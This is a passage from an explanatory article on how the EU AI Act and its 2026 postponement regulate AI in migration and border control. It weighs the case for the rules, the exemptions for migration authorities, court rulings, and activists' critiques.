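The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the other high-risk rules too, moving the start date for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless a significant change in design triggers the rules earlier. An immigration office that introduces a risk-scoring system in the summer of 2027 could therefore use it for three years before the high-risk safeguards apply. The regulation did not change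 the separate deadline for the databases.

### The case for the law

Governments want to know who is entering, identify security threats and process large numbers of applications. Frontex has described the travel authorisation system as a way to keep out people who pose a security risk. Supporters in Europe also commonly argue that border technology saves lives. A UK Home Office spokesperson told reporters that investment in border security and technology saves "tens of thousands of lives" a year by preventing dangerous Channel crossings, according to Inkstick's *For Migrants, Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Roadblock to Europe*. The UK is outside the EU, and the spokesperson gave no method for the estimate.

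A ban can also stop useful applications. Hope Barker of the Border Violence Monitoring Network, who was quoted alongside Smith in the 2023 press release, said that drones "can and should be used" to find vulnerable people and organise rescues. A rule on how authorities use drones could still allow this.

The European Commission justifies the high-risk rules on the grounds that migrants are often vulnerable and depend on the decisions of public authorities. It therefore considers accuracy, non-discrimination and transparency especially important. Regulating AI has a practical advantage over returning to purely human judgement, because an auditor can run thousands of test applications through a documented system and see whether nationality alone changes the score. Visa officers can also be prejudiced, and it is difficult to reconstruct why one of them distrusted an applicant.

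The EU AI Act also addresses push-backs, at least in principle. *Recital 60* says that states must never use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to infringe non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to a place where they face persecution or other serious harm. A recital guides how a law is interpreted and does not create a separate duty, but these obligations bind EU states anyway. It is difficult to prove that a particular system contributed to a violation.

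The EU AI Act makes exceptions for migration authorities. They do not have to register their high-risk systems in the public part of the EU database, so an applicant or a journalist may not know that a system exists. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive this in migration control if they consider the check disproportionate. Brouwer wrongly extends the two-person rule to all high-risk systems, but is right that the Act does not explain when the check would be disproportionate. The coalition also objected to what it called a blanket exemption for national security. The exemption is narrower, covering only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but governments have considerable room to decide what those purposes are.

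Other laws fill some of the gaps. Brouwer cites *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the EU Court of Justice prohibited the use of self-learning systems to set risk profiles under the airline passenger data scheme. The court also held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to challenge them. The judgment supports Smith's concern about opaque scores. It also shows that migrants have enforceable rights outside the AI Act. Smith's contrast between rights for everyone and exemptions for migrants tends to obscure this.

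### Which criticisms hold up

Brouwer's analysis supports Smith and the coalition on lie detectors, the omission of forecasting, the long delay for the databases and the lack of public information. It also supports Smith's doubts about the reliability of dialect tests. It does not show that officials trust scores too much. That would require evidence of how often officials follow a wrong recommendation, and Smith gives none in these texts. Brouwer also does not document forecasts leading to push-backs.

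Legal analysis cannot settle Smith's wider claim. If a police scanner never misidentified anyone and officers stopped people entirely at random, most of the objections about error and discrimination would disappear, but the scanner would still help the state find and deport undocumented people. A government that considers those deportations legitimate would call it a success, but to Smith it would still serve an unjust policy. Someone can therefore accept all of Brouwer's criticisms of the Act and disagree with Smith about the scanner.

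### After the AI Act

In 2024, while still at PICUM, Smith was interviewed with the rest of the coalition's core group for the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*. She said she was proud of what they had achieved in Parliament and of the shared analysis behind it, but called the final law "a disappointment in many ways".

By then she had turned her attention to the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a package of laws adopted that year. She said the pact wrote into law practices that some member states had been trying out for years, including rapid border procedures and the de facto detention of people during screening. She thought it did very little to open safe and regular routes to Europe, and that technology was likely to reinforce some of the harmful practices.

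She also said that although governments are responsible for migration policy, the private companies that sell border technology have a strong economic interest in closed borders and have helped to shape that policy. The industry that builds AI systems is close to the subject of her current research for the Tech Infrastructure Coalition.

Smith appears to have published nothing under her own name since leaving PICUM, so her view of the 2026 decision to postpone the rules on high-risk AI is not on record.
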